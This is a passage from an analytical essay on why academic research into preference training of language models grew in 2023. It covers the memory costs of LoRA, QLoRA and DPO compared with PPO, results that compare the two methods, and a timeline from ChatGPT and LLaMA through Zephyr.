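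The two surveys had different questions and respondents, but neither suggests that academics ever had plenty of hardware. The supply account therefore has to rest on the change in what a researcher could do with four GPUs.

More recent sources mainly add funding figures. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still cites the 2024 survey for the number of GPUs. It reports that research spending at the 90th percentile of American computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending in the bottom quarter hardly changed. A national program, the NAIRR pilot, gave computing resources to about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a center to run a permanent version. All of this came too late to help with papers written in 2023.

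Training a good base model on four GPUs was impractical. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch would take 170 days on four A100s and 1,769 days on four RTX 3090s, even with the best settings they could find. Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less time, but it can still require more memory than a university has.

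### Where the memory goes

A GPU works quickly only on data in its own memory, and training a model takes far more memory than running it. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, set out an accounting that researchers still use, for example in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026). For every parameter in training, the GPUs must hold:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself, as a 16-bit number
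- 2 bytes for its gradient, the direction and size of the change that would improve the result
- 4 bytes for a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter, because tiny updates would otherwise disappear in rounding
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients, which Adam, the usual training algorithm, uses to choose the size of each update

Training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 GB. A frozen model of the same size needs only 2 bytes per parameter, or 14 GB, because it has no updates to keep track of.

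These figures leave out activations, the intermediate results that a GPU stores while it processes a text, so the real memory requirement is always higher. Activations take up more memory as the texts get longer and as each batch includes more of them.

### LoRA

Seven-eighths of the memory in that count exists only to support updates. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed updating far fewer numbers. A language model consists mostly of large matrices, grids of numbers that multiply whatever passes through them. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in a matrix W₀. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

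W = W₀ + BA

Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. B then has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is a small number called the rank. The product BA is as large as W₀, but training adjusts only B and A. At rank 8 they contain 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W₀. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same dimensions as its example. All of B's entries start at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

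A low rank limits what the model can learn. With rank 8, every row of the change to W₀ must be a mixture of the same eight patterns. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a trained model to a new task needs only simple changes of this kind, and their tests supported this. On a standard set of language-understanding tasks, RoBERTa-large averaged 89.0 with LoRA, which trained 0.8 million parameters, and 88.9 when the researchers trained all 355 million. For GPT-3, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB and made training about 25% faster.

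### QLoRA

LoRA removes most of the memory needed for gradients and optimizer states, so the frozen weights take up nearly all the memory still in use. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) compressed those weights from 16 bits per parameter to 4.

Four bits can represent only 16 different values. The weights of a trained network usually follow a bell curve centered on zero, so QLoRA spaces its 16 values closely around zero and widely at the edges, so that each one represents about the same number of weights. It also divides the weights into blocks of 64 and scales each block by its own constant, which limits the loss of precision from an unusually large weight to that weight's block. At 32 bits each, the constants would add half a bit per parameter, so QLoRA compresses them too, which reduces the addition to 0.127 bits.

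Weights stored this coarsely would be hard to train, because most updates would be smaller than the gap between allowed values. LoRA avoids this problem by freezing them and training only the small added matrices, which stay at 16 bits throughout. The GPU converts each frozen matrix back to 16 bits before using it.

For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, Dettmers and colleagues put the compressed weights at about 5 GB and the added matrices at 26 MB. For a 65-billion-parameter model, they reduced the total from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, which fits on one workstation GPU. (The 780 GB works out at 12 bytes per parameter, so they presumably left out the 32-bit copy.)

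The QLoRA paper reports training more than 1,000 models with the method. The best took 24 hours to train on a single GPU and reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a chatbot benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge. The paper also warns that chatbot benchmarks of the time were not trustworthy, so the score is weak evidence that the model was as good as ChatGPT. The short training time and the number of models are good evidence that a small group could now run many experiments. Matching full fine-tuning on large models required adapters on every layer, because LoRA's usual setup, which adapts only some of a model's matrices, fell short.

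### How DPO learns from one preference

LoRA and QLoRA reduce the cost of almost any kind of fine-tuning. DPO changes what the fine-tuning has to do. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built it on the exact solution to the RLHF problem: a model q that gives each answer its probability under the starting model π₀, multiplied by e^(r(x, y)/β) and divided by Z(x). To see why no other model can do better, substitute the definition of q into the quantity that RLHF tries to raise, which then becomes

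β · log Z(x) − β · log[π(y|x) / q(y|x)]

The first term does not depend on π. The average of the logarithm in the second term, over the answers that π writes, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π is from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when π and q are identical. The best possible model is therefore q.

For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The second answer has a reward of 1, the others have a reward of 0, and β is 1. Multiplying the second probability by e (about 2.72) gives 0.82, so the three numbers now add up to Z = 1.52. Dividing each by 1.52 gives new probabilities of 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13.

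The same numbers show why DPO never needs Z. The logarithm of 0.54/0.3 is 0.58 and the logarithm of 0.33/0.5 is −0.42. Adding log Z, which is 0.42, recovers the rewards of 1 and 0. But the gap between 0.58 and −0.42 is already 1, the same as the gap between the true rewards, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore train a language model π directly on recorded preferences, using this loss for each pair:

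loss = −log σ( β · log[π(chosen|x) / π₀(chosen|x)] − β · log[π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x)] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3. The chosen answer is now about 7 times as likely as it was under the starting model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The expression inside σ is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5. The model's implied probability that people prefer the chosen answer is therefore σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47. Before training, both changes were zero, so the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

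The size of the next adjustment depends on how wrong the model still is. For this pair, its weight is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. If the changes had gone the other way, making the expression −0.5, the weight would be 0.62. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause a model to degenerate.

A weakness of the formula, as Lambert points out, is that it counts only the margin between the two answers. If the log-probability of the chosen answer falls by 1 and that of the rejected answer falls by 6, the expression is again 0.5 and the loss is again 0.47, even though the chosen answer has become less likely.

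### A 7-billion-parameter model on four GPUs

RLHF with PPO needs four networks in memory. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes software for this kind of training, lists the model in training, the reward model, a frozen reference copy of the starting model, and a critic, a network that estimates how much reward an answer will earn. Training updates the language model and the critic. If each network has 7 billion parameters, the total is

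2 × 112 GB + 2 × 14 GB = 252 GB

DPO needs only the model in training and the frozen reference copy:

112 GB + 14 GB = 126 GB

With QLoRA, DPO does not need a separate reference copy, because the starting model stays frozen in memory and switching off the added matrices restores it exactly. If those matrices contain 0.2% as many numbers as the model, training them takes about 0.2 GB, at 16 bytes per number. The compressed model takes another 5 GB, for a total of a little over 5 GB. PPO with QLoRA would need four compressed networks, or about 21 GB.

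| Method | Memory without activations | Four 24 GB GPUs (96 GB) | Four 80 GB GPUs (320 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 252 GB | Does not fit | Fits, with 68 GB left |
| DPO | 126 GB | Does not fit | Fits, with 194 GB left |
| PPO with QLoRA | About 21 GB | Fits | Fits |
| DPO with QLoRA | About 5 GB | Fits on one GPU | Fits on one GPU |

By this count, DPO halves the memory and QLoRA cuts it by a factor of 12 for PPO and 24 for DPO. A group with four 24 GB GPUs could not fully fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model with either PPO or DPO, but it could use either with QLoRA. DPO without QLoRA mainly helped groups with mid-sized machines, such as four 48 GB GPUs, whose combined 192 GB is enough for DPO but not for PPO. A group with four A100s could already fit PPO, but such a machine cost about $85,000.

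Researchers can reduce these totals further. *OpenRLHF* describes merging the language model with the reference copy, and the critic with the reward model, which would bring PPO with QLoRA down to about 11 GB. In DPO, a researcher can run the reference copy over the whole dataset once, save its probabilities, and remove it from memory. Lambert writes in the textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that this halves peak memory use. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) likewise write in *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that the reference copy doubles memory use. These estimates are about right for LoRA, where weights take up nearly all the memory, but in full fine-tuning the copy takes up only 14 GB of 126.

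### What DPO added

Hu and colleagues described LoRA as "agnostic to training objective", so it reduced the memory PPO needed too. If memory had been the only obstacle, academics could have used PPO with LoRA, and DPO would have mattered much less. DPO's main contribution was to remove three other obstacles.

DPO saves time by training on stored answers, whereas PPO needs new ones throughout training. A language model writes one token at a time, so generating a 500-token answer takes 500 runs of the model, one after another. Calculating the probability of an existing answer takes a single run, because the GPU can process all 500 tokens at once. LoRA does not shorten generation, because a model with added matrices writes no faster than the original.

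PPO was also unstable and took tuning to make it work. Rafailov and colleagues described RLHF as a "complex and often unstable procedure". They tested a model with 6 billion parameters that a well-known open project had trained with PPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, and could not find any prompt or setting at which it did better than the base model.

Rafailov and colleagues also compared DPO with PPO on summarizing Reddit posts, starting from the same 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to ones written by people 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. When human judges compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. PPO's results also depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At high temperatures, PPO could do as badly as the base model. The researchers had hardly tuned DPO,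 but they were testing their own method, and someone with more experience of PPO might have got better results from it.

DPO also reduced the engineering work. RLHF with PPO has two training stages and several networks that must work together, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the result without causing an obvious error. A researcher can add the DPO loss to ordinary fine-tuning code in a few lines. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which Lambert co-wrote, lists three areas in which DPO is more efficient than PPO: compute, speed and engineering effort.

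These savings matter more for research than for making one good model. To publish a new method, a doctoral student has to run it many times, with different settings and datasets, and compare it with several older methods. If each run takes a few hours on one GPU, the student can do this within a semester. With PPO, every run involves a reward model, a critic and many settings to tune, and a disappointing result may only mean that the student tuned them badly.

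### Cheapness against quality

Early results suggested that DPO was better than PPO as well as cheaper. But in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (April 2024), Xu, Fu and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, pointed out that methods like DPO led the academic benchmarks while the most successful products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, relied on PPO. They concluded that academics had been using PPO badly.

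They used an example with three possible answers to show how DPO can go wrong. The starting model gives the first two answers a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. The training data contains one judgement, that the first answer is better than the second. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer has a probability of zero, so DPO might produce a model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third, which nobody has judged, 90% of the time. PPO could not do this, because its penalty rules out any answer that the starting model would never give. The example is extreme, since a real model gives every answer at least a tiny probability, but it shows why DPO is sensitive to gaps in the data.

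Xu and colleagues found the same problem in practice when they trained Llama 2 7B, already instruction-tuned on the Alpaca data, on judgements about which answers were safer. The model's answers were safe 55% of the time with DPO and 99.5% with PPO. When the researchers first tuned the model on safe answers from the same dataset, DPO's figure rose to 72%. Dropping the pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe raised it to 96%. Repeatedly generating new answers with the current model, scoring them with a reward model and running DPO again raised it to 99.9%, but the answers were much less helpful than PPO's.

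The gap between PPO and DPO was modest on ordinary dialogue but much larger on programming problems. In dialogue, GPT-4 judged PPO's answer better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and called the rest ties. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. With 34-billion-parameter models, instruction tuning alone solved 15.2% of the problems, PPO solved 22.4% and DPO solved none. The researchers saw DPO's score as a sign of its limitations. Poor training settings may also explain why the model wrote meaningless code, so the zero is weaker evidence than the dialogue results. PPO's reward on these problems came from test cases, so the experiment did not measure how well PPO learns from human preferences.

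The programming results also show how much PPO's quality depends on its setup. On APPS, another set of programming problems, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems after instruction tuning. PPO with a common setup and small batches of 64 examples reduced that to 18.0%. Normalizing one quantity in the calculation brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and gradually updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. A researcher who tried PPO without knowing about these changes, or without the memory for large batches, could reasonably have concluded that it did not work.

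PPO's advantage also depended on the size of the model:

| Model size | Instruction tuning | Repeated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

On APPS's introductory problems, PPO gave no improvement over instruction tuning at 7 billion parameters, a size that many academics used. It gave a clear improvement at 34 billion, but training at that size would have needed about 1,150 GB for the language model, the critic and the reference copy, assuming 16 bytes for each trained parameter and 2 for each frozen one. That is at least fifteen 80 GB GPUs, not counting memory for activations.

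*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, found that online methods, which train on fresh answers from the current model, clearly outperformed offline methods such as DPO. Neither worse data nor data that covered too few kinds of answer was enough by itself to explain the gap. Offline training made models good at telling which of two answers was better but worse at writing answers. Xiao and colleagues describe another study, in which the reward model implied by DPO was on average 3% less accurate than an ordinary reward model on unfamiliar data.

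Academics who chose DPO in 2023 could point to published evidence that it was cheaper than PPO and at least as good, so their choice does not show that they gave up quality to save money. From the spring of 2024, academics had good reason to think that well-tuned PPO could do better. Cost is a more likely reason for those who kept working on DPO after that, although habit and the small size of their models are also possible reasons.

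Companies with plenty of computers used DPO too. Lambert's list of models trained with DPO or a variant includes Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B, and several 2025 models, such as the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. He now calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model", and thinks most large laboratories have the engineers to get better results in other ways. DPO's low cost therefore also appealed to organizations that could have afforded PPO, so it is harder to treat interest in DPO as a purely academic response to scarcity.

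DPO's faults also gave academics research problems. Xiao and colleagues organize their survey of DPO research around its known problems, including poor results on unfamiliar data, the choice of β and the gap between offline and online methods. Some proposed improvements aimed to reduce computing needs further. CPO dropped the reference copy of the model to save memory and time, and ORPO combined instruction tuning and preference training in one stage, which also removed the need for the copy.

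## Whether the papers followed ChatGPT or the open models

LoRA and DPO made preference experiments affordable, but they did not necessarily cause the surge in papers. The order of events is weak evidence either way because LLaMA, QLoRA and DPO all came out within six months of ChatGPT.

| Date | Event | What it gave academics |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | A famous example of preference training |
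| 24 February 2023 | Meta releases LLaMA | Strong weights, for researchers who applied |
| About 3 March 2023 | An anonymous user posts LLaMA's weights online | Strong weights for anyone |
| 13 March 2023 | Stanford releases Alpaca | A cheap recipe for instruction tuning |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | A better model to prompt, and soon a judge of answers |
| 11 to 13 April 2023 | RRHF and RAFT | Preference training without reinforcement learning |
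| 28 April 2023 | Stability AI releases StableVicuna | An open chatbot trained with PPO |
| 17 May 2023 | Google publishes SLiC-HF | Another substitute for reinforcement learning |
| 23 May 2023 | QLoRA | Fine-tuning on one GPU |
| 29 May 2023 | DPO | Preference training without a reward model |
| 18 July 2023 | Meta releases Llama 2 | Better weights, and a detailed account of Meta's RLHF |
| 27 September 2023 | Mistral releases Mistral 7B | A much stronger small model |
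| Late October 2023 | Hugging Face releases Zephyr-β | The first influential model trained with DPO |
| Mid-November 2023 | The Allen Institute releases Tülu 2 | DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model |
| January to May 2024 | CPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO | Variants of DPO |

### What the published counts measure

Nobody seems to have published a month-by-month count of academic papers on preference alignment. The existing studies either count something broader or leave out the months needed to tell whether the papers followed ChatGPT or the open models.

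*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, a review by Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), gives a baseline because its search ended on 17 February 2023, a week before LLaMA was released. The reviewers searched the main archive of computational linguistics and the language section of arXiv, where most AI researchers post papers before peer review. They looked for titles with at least two words from a list that included "alignment", "feedback", "reinforcement", "preferences" and "helpful", then read the abstracts and introductions and followed up the references. They found 72 papers that trained models to produce text people prefer or value. Fifty of these used large language models, a category they date from 2018.

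Fifty papers in about five years is a small literature, and it includes company work such as InstructGPT. A title search misses some papers, so the true number was higher. Repeating the same search for 2023 and 2024 would fairly measure the surge.

Later studies count all papers on language models. In *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected papers from four arXiv AI categories and kept those with any of 90 keywords in the title or abstract. In *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge the titles and abstracts of papers from 77 computer science conferences. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) used software to extract keywords from papers at five AI conferences and counted those containing the phrase "language model".

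| Study | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kostikova and colleagues | 5,726 | 13,361 | 27,700 |
| Xia and colleagues | 2,027 | 3,854 | 7,109 |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | Under 340 | 944 | Not stated |

The first two series roughly double each year. The whole field was also growing, but more slowly. The arXiv categories that Kostikova and colleagues searched grew by 26% in 2023 and 29% in 2024. Submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, rose 47% for 2024 and 61% for 2025, according to *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* (Zou, 2024). A 50% rise in preference papers in a year would therefore be about as fast as the growth in ICLR submissions.

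The totals also depend heavily on the search terms. Khanbayov and Kurban counted five papers on "large language models" at the 2022 meeting of ACL, the main computational linguistics conference, while Kostikova and colleagues' keywords matched 294. Their keyword list was broad. When they used a model to check the abstracts, they found that a fifth of the arXiv papers it matched did not mention language models.

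Annual totals cannot separate events a few weeks apart, but conference deadlines offer a finer measure. Kostikova and colleagues give counts for each conference, and authors submit their papers to ACL and EMNLP on known dates. Dividing the keyword matches by the total for each conference gives these shares:

| Conference | Submission deadline | Papers matching the keywords |
|---|---|---|
| ACL 2022 | November 2021 | 28% |
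| EMNLP 2022 | June 2022 | 38% |
| ACL 2023 | January 2023 | 42% |
| EMNLP 2023 | June 2023 | 56% |
| ACL 2024 | February 2024 | 77% |
| EMNLP 2024 | June 2024 | 81% |

The share rose by 4 percentage points in the seven months up to January 2023, which include ChatGPT's first seven weeks, and by 14 points in the next five months. The larger rise in the second period is only weak evidence that LLaMA was the cause, because few papers that ChatGPT inspired could have been ready by January. OpenAI also opened an API for the ChatGPT model on 1 March, within a week of LLaMA's release, at a tenth of the price of its older GPT-3.5 models. Academics therefore gained a strong open model to train and a cheap closed one to prompt at almost the same time. ACL and EMNLP may attract slightly different papers, and authors can rewrite their abstracts after acceptance, so small differences in the table mean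 little.

None of these studies isolates preference alignment. *Paper Espresso* does track RLHF as a keyword each month, but its data begins in May 2023, too late to cover the months around ChatGPT and LLaMA. It also covers only the 2% to 3% of arXiv papers that Hugging Face users voted for on a daily list. RLHF peaked as a share of its reinforcement learning papers in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT and 8 months after Zephyr, but the number of RLHF papers could have kept rising after that.

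Citations measure attention more directly than paper counts do. Leiter, Belouadi and colleagues (2024) ranked 127,127 AI papers from January 2023 to September 2024 by comparing each paper's citations with those of papers posted the same week. DPO rose from 22nd in their September 2023 list to 14th in January 2024 and 7th in this one, with 2,025 citations by 20 November 2024. QLoRA, which was heavily cited from the start, fell from 9th in June 2023 to 18th. But citations come from companies as well as universities, and researchers can cite a method without using it.

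### The twelve weeks before LLaMA

For twelve weeks, academics had ChatGPT as an example but no comparable open model. If commercial or public interest alone could lead academics to do experimental work, there should be some sign of it from this period.

There was plenty of activity after ChatGPT, but little of it was research. In *Aligning Open Language Models*, a 2024 Stanford talk, Lambert recalled several meetings in which people told him to build an open ChatGPT. He said everyone was announcing such a project and looking for partners, while many were still learning basics such as how a dialogue agent differs from a model that only predicts text. In retrospect he found the goal "wild", because ChatGPT was a whole product, and nobody can release a product as a set of weights. In his account, the work began to make sense once it was based on actual models, and "none of this happens without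 LLAMA."

The nonprofit LAION organized OpenAssistant in December 2022, recruiting volunteers to write and rate conversations. Lambert describes the result, published on 15 April 2023, as the first open dataset of human-written instructions. More than 13,500 people contributed 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. The organizers wanted to "democratize research on large-scale alignment". ChatGPT prompted this work before LLaMA existed, but the volunteers were unpaid.

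Academics did not need open weights to do theory either. In January 2023, Banghua Zhu, Jiantao Jiao and Michael Jordan at Berkeley posted *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, a mathematical analysis of learning rewards from rankings. It came out eight weeks after ChatGPT, so they may well have started it before ChatGPT's release. That November, Zhu, Jiao and others at Berkeley released Starling, a chatbot they trained with a reward model and a new dataset of ranked answers. They built it on a descendant of Mistral 7B, so they could not have made it before the open models arrived. By Lambert's account, Starling beat every model at the time except GPT-4 on MT-Bench.

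Only twelve weeks passed between the releases of ChatGPT and LLaMA. A group that started an RLHF project with an older open model on the day ChatGPT came out might easily have had nothing to publish by late February. The supply account predicts a shortage of experimental papers before LLaMA, but the shortage would also be expected if the work took more than three months.

### Instruction tuning and the doubts about RLHF

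LLaMA's release quickly set off a burst of model building. After Alpaca, Lambert said, "it felt like there was a new model every week". Vicuna followed on 30 March, Koala on 3 April and Dolly on 12 April. All used instruction tuning, and none used RLHF.

Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations that people had shared through a browser plug-in called ShareGPT. Lambert considers this data very important to the progress of open models, because it contained the kinds of requests people actually made to ChatGPT. Collecting human preferences would have cost far more, and developers could improve their models quickly without them.

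Many people also doubted that preference training was necessary. In *Tülu 3*, a November 2024 post announcing a later Allen Institute model, Lambert describes the months after Alpaca as a period of skepticism about RLHF, when a common phrase was "instruction tuning is enough for alignment". The doubt lasted longest among open groups, which could not afford the human data, but he says many companies shared it. He gives no figures, and because he had bet his career on RLHF, he may remember the doubters as more numerous than they were.

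If he is right, commercial demand does not explain the spring of 2023 well. Companies wanted chatbots and people who could fine-tune models. But a student who chose research topics by what employers valued had little reason to prefer RLHF to instruction tuning while many employers thought they could do without it. The reason became clearer in July, when Meta's Llama 2 paper described its RLHF in detail and praised the results. Lambert said that, for someone from reinforcement learning, it was "shocking" to read language researchers calling the technique cheap and quick.

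Llama 2 is hard to assign to just one account. It gave academics better weights, and it was also the strongest public evidence so far that a large company valued preference training. Lambert observed in 2023 that RLHF papers had increased a lot since August. The increase came directly after this release, so either account could explain it.

### Preference methods before DPO

Some researchers did work on preferences during the period of doubt. The company Stability AI released StableVicuna, the first open chatbot trained with RLHF in Lambert's history. It used OpenAssistant's conversations for instruction tuning, and Anthropic's preference data and a Stanford collection for the reward model and PPO. Lambert calls it "ahead of its time", but it did not lead many others to try PPO.

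Two groups had already proposed ways to avoid PPO. Researchers at Alibaba and Tsinghua University developed RRHF, and a team led by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology developed RAFT. Xiao and colleagues group both as methods that sample several answers, score them with a trained reward model, and fine-tune the language model without a reinforcement learning algorithm.

RAFT does this in the simplest way. The model generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the researchers train the model on those as if they were instruction-tuning examples. They can then repeat the process with the improved model.

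RRHF also learns from the worse answers. For each answer it calculates the average log-probability per token, p, which measures how natural the model finds the answer. Whenever a lower-scoring answer has a higher p than a better one, the loss increases by the difference:

loss for a pair = max(0, p(worse) − p(better))

If the reward model scores answer A above answer B, but the language model gives A an average log-probability of −1.2 per token and B an average of −0.8, the ranking loss is 0.4. Training raises A's probability and lowers B's until A's average is no longer below B's, after which the pair adds nothing to this loss. RRHF also adds an ordinary instruction-tuning loss on the best answer, which stops the model from drifting into nonsense. RRHF removes PPO's critic and frozen reference copy of the model, but it still needs a reward model.

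Both groups ran their language experiments on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and both papers appeared within seven weeks of its release. This speed suggests that the researchers already had the idea and were waiting for a good model. DPO cannot have started academic preference research, because these groups were looking for a way around PPO before DPO existed.

Google's SLiC-HF, which appeared twelve days before DPO, also avoided reinforcement learning, although Google had ample computing power, so some industry researchers also wanted something simpler than PPO. In July, researchers led by a group at Fudan University published *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models*, a long study of which details make PPO stable. At least one academic group was therefore willing to work on PPO when a method that needed less computing was available.

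### The models in the DPO paper

The DPO paper did not use LLaMA. Rafailov and colleagues ran their experiments on three older or smaller open models:

- GPT-2 large, with 774 million parameters, for controlling the sentiment of film reviews
- GPT-J, with 6 billion, for summarizing Reddit posts
- Pythia-2.8B, for single-turn dialogue

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released GPT-J in June 2021 and was publishing Pythia in early 2023. The Stanford team used GPT-J for its summarization experiment, which it could have done at any time in the previous two years. Inventing DPO therefore did not require LLaMA, and a strong form of the supply account, in which nothing could begin until Meta acted, is wrong.

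This supports the demand account only a little. Something other than new weights must explain why the Stanford team worked on the problem in 2023 and not in 2021. ChatGPT's fame is an obvious candidate, but it may also be that nobody had thought of the derivation earlier. One paper is not enough to tell which mattered more.

Results on these small models could not convince people who wanted to build chatbots, because a method that improved film reviews and Reddit summaries might not improve an assistant that people would compare with ChatGPT. It took another five months to show that the method worked for such assistants too.

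### Why DPO had to wait for Zephyr

According to *Tülu 3*, no clearly influential model used DPO until the fall of 2023. Academics had open weights, QLoRA, DPO and a very visible commercial market for chatbots from June to September, so under the simplest version of either account, they should have been training DPO models all summer.

Lambert blames one setting, the learning rate. Zephyr's developers found that DPO needed a rate of about 0.0000005, a fortieth of the roughly 0.00002 commonly used for instruction tuning. Researchers who kept their usual settings would have got poor models and might reasonably have blamed the method. Christopher Manning, one of DPO's inventors, later thanked Lambert for "saving DPO".

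Data mattered too. Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset that researchers, mostly at Tsinghua University, published at the start of October 2023. In early results that Lambert presented in the Stanford lecture, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* applied DPO to the same 13-billion-parameter model with each of two datasets. Anthropic's human preference data slightly improved conversation, safety and truthfulness, and UltraFeedback improved them more. Until October, the open dataset that most people would have tried was Anthropic's, the weaker of the two.

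Zephyr-β had 7 billion parameters and scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the 13-billion-parameter Alpaca had scored 4.53. Most of that gap must come from Zephyr's better base model and instruction data, since its developers changed those as well. Tülu 2 then used DPO on Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters, and the largest scored 7.89. Lambert says this strongly confirmed the Zephyr result and began the serious debate over DPO and PPO.

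Preference researchers had noticed DPO before Zephyr-β came out. DPO was 22nd in Leiter and colleagues' list of September 2023, and Google DeepMind's IPO, a variant that addresses a weakness in DPO's theory, appeared a week before Zephyr-β. Zephyr persuaded model builders and probably brought many new people to DPO, but the increase in RLHF papers, which Lambert dated from August, began before either IPO or Zephyr.

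There were also enough early papers to need sorting. In Interconnects' *RLHF lit. review #1 and missing pieces in RLHF*, which discusses a paper from October 2023, Lambert sorted new work into categories, including one for new training methods. He wrote that it all felt like "the very early days of a field".

The five-month delay suggests that neither commercial value nor downloadable tools were enough on their own. A well-funded company might have found the learning rate sooner by running more experiments, but small groups depended on someone else to publish it.

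### LLaMA and Mistral as triggers

LLaMA and Mistral 7B are the open models most often credited with prompting new research. They differed in license and quality, and these differences affected companies and universities unequally.

Meta released LLaMA for noncommercial research and gave the weights to people who applied. University researchers could use it legally from the start, and after the leak nobody had to wait for approval. The license mainly complicated publishing models built on LLaMA. The Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala teams released only the differences between their weights and LLaMA's, so users had to obtain the original weights and add the differences to them.

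For a company, the license was a serious obstacle. Databricks, which sells data software, built Dolly on Pythia and advertised it as the first open, commercially viable instruction-tuned model. Databricks employees wrote 15,000 training examples by hand. Dolly scored 3.28 on MT-Bench, well below Alpaca, although the two were about the same size. Llama 2's license allowed most companies to use the model commercially, and Mistral 7B was released under the Apache 2.0 license, which permits nearly any use.

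Academics already had permission to do research on LLaMA, so Llama 2 and Mistral must have affected universities mostly through their quality rather than their licenses. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth as many parameters. Mistral reported that its 7-billion-parameter model beat the 13-billion Llama 2 on every test it ran. For a group with four GPUs, an improvement at 7 billion parameters is more useful than one at 70 billion.

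LLaMA nevertheless had a far wider effect. By November 2024, Leiter and colleagues counted 9,170 citations for LLaMA, 8,402 for Llama 2 and 1,323 for Mistral 7B. Llama 2 had been available for only ten weeks longer than Mistral 7B, so its head start explains little of the gap between them. In Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* (2026), an automatically generated count that nobody reviewed, the share of AI papers naming Llama in the title or abstract rose from 0.07% in the first quarter of 2023 to 0.80% in the second. This is only a hint of how quickly LLaMA spread, because it existed for only the last five weeks of the first quarter and a paper can name a model without training it.

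Mistral had a narrower but important influence on preference research, because it gave Zephyr a base good enough for a small DPO model to attract notice. Tülu 2 used DPO successfully on Llama 2, which had been out since July, so the method did not depend on Mistral. Someone with UltraFeedback and the right learning rate could have shown the same thing in August.

Universities published more as these models spread. Xia and colleagues found that Google ranked first or second for papers on language models every year from 2019 to 2023. By 2024, Tsinghua University, Nanyang Technological University, Zhejiang University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology were among the leaders. They suggest that access to open models is one likely reason, along with more collaboration with industry and more university interest in AI. They did not test these explanations, and their count covers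 all research on language models, not just preference alignment.

### What a gap of a few weeks can decide

Research takes a variable amount of time, so when events are close together, it is hard to tell from a paper's date which one prompted it. Suppose a paper appears between two and nine months after the event that prompted it. Papers prompted by ChatGPT would then appear from the end of January to the end of August 2023, those prompted by LLaMA from late April to late November, and those prompted by DPO from late July to the following February. The rise in August that Lambert noticed falls within all three periods.

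Monthly counts would not solve the problem. Leiter and colleagues found that papers appear on arXiv in waves, which they had earlier attributed to conference schedules. A researcher who finished in July might not post the paper until the ICLR deadline in late September. An increase in one month may therefore reflect a deadline more than any event shortly before it.

The order of events still rules out some explanations. RRHF and RAFT came before DPO, so DPO did not start academic work on preferences. Academics first tried several alternatives to PPO on LLaMA, though LLaMA was not needed to invent DPO. Zephyr came too late to have started the increase. The order cannot show whether academics would have used LLaMA for preference research without ChatGPT, because every preference paper that used LLaMA came out after both had been released.

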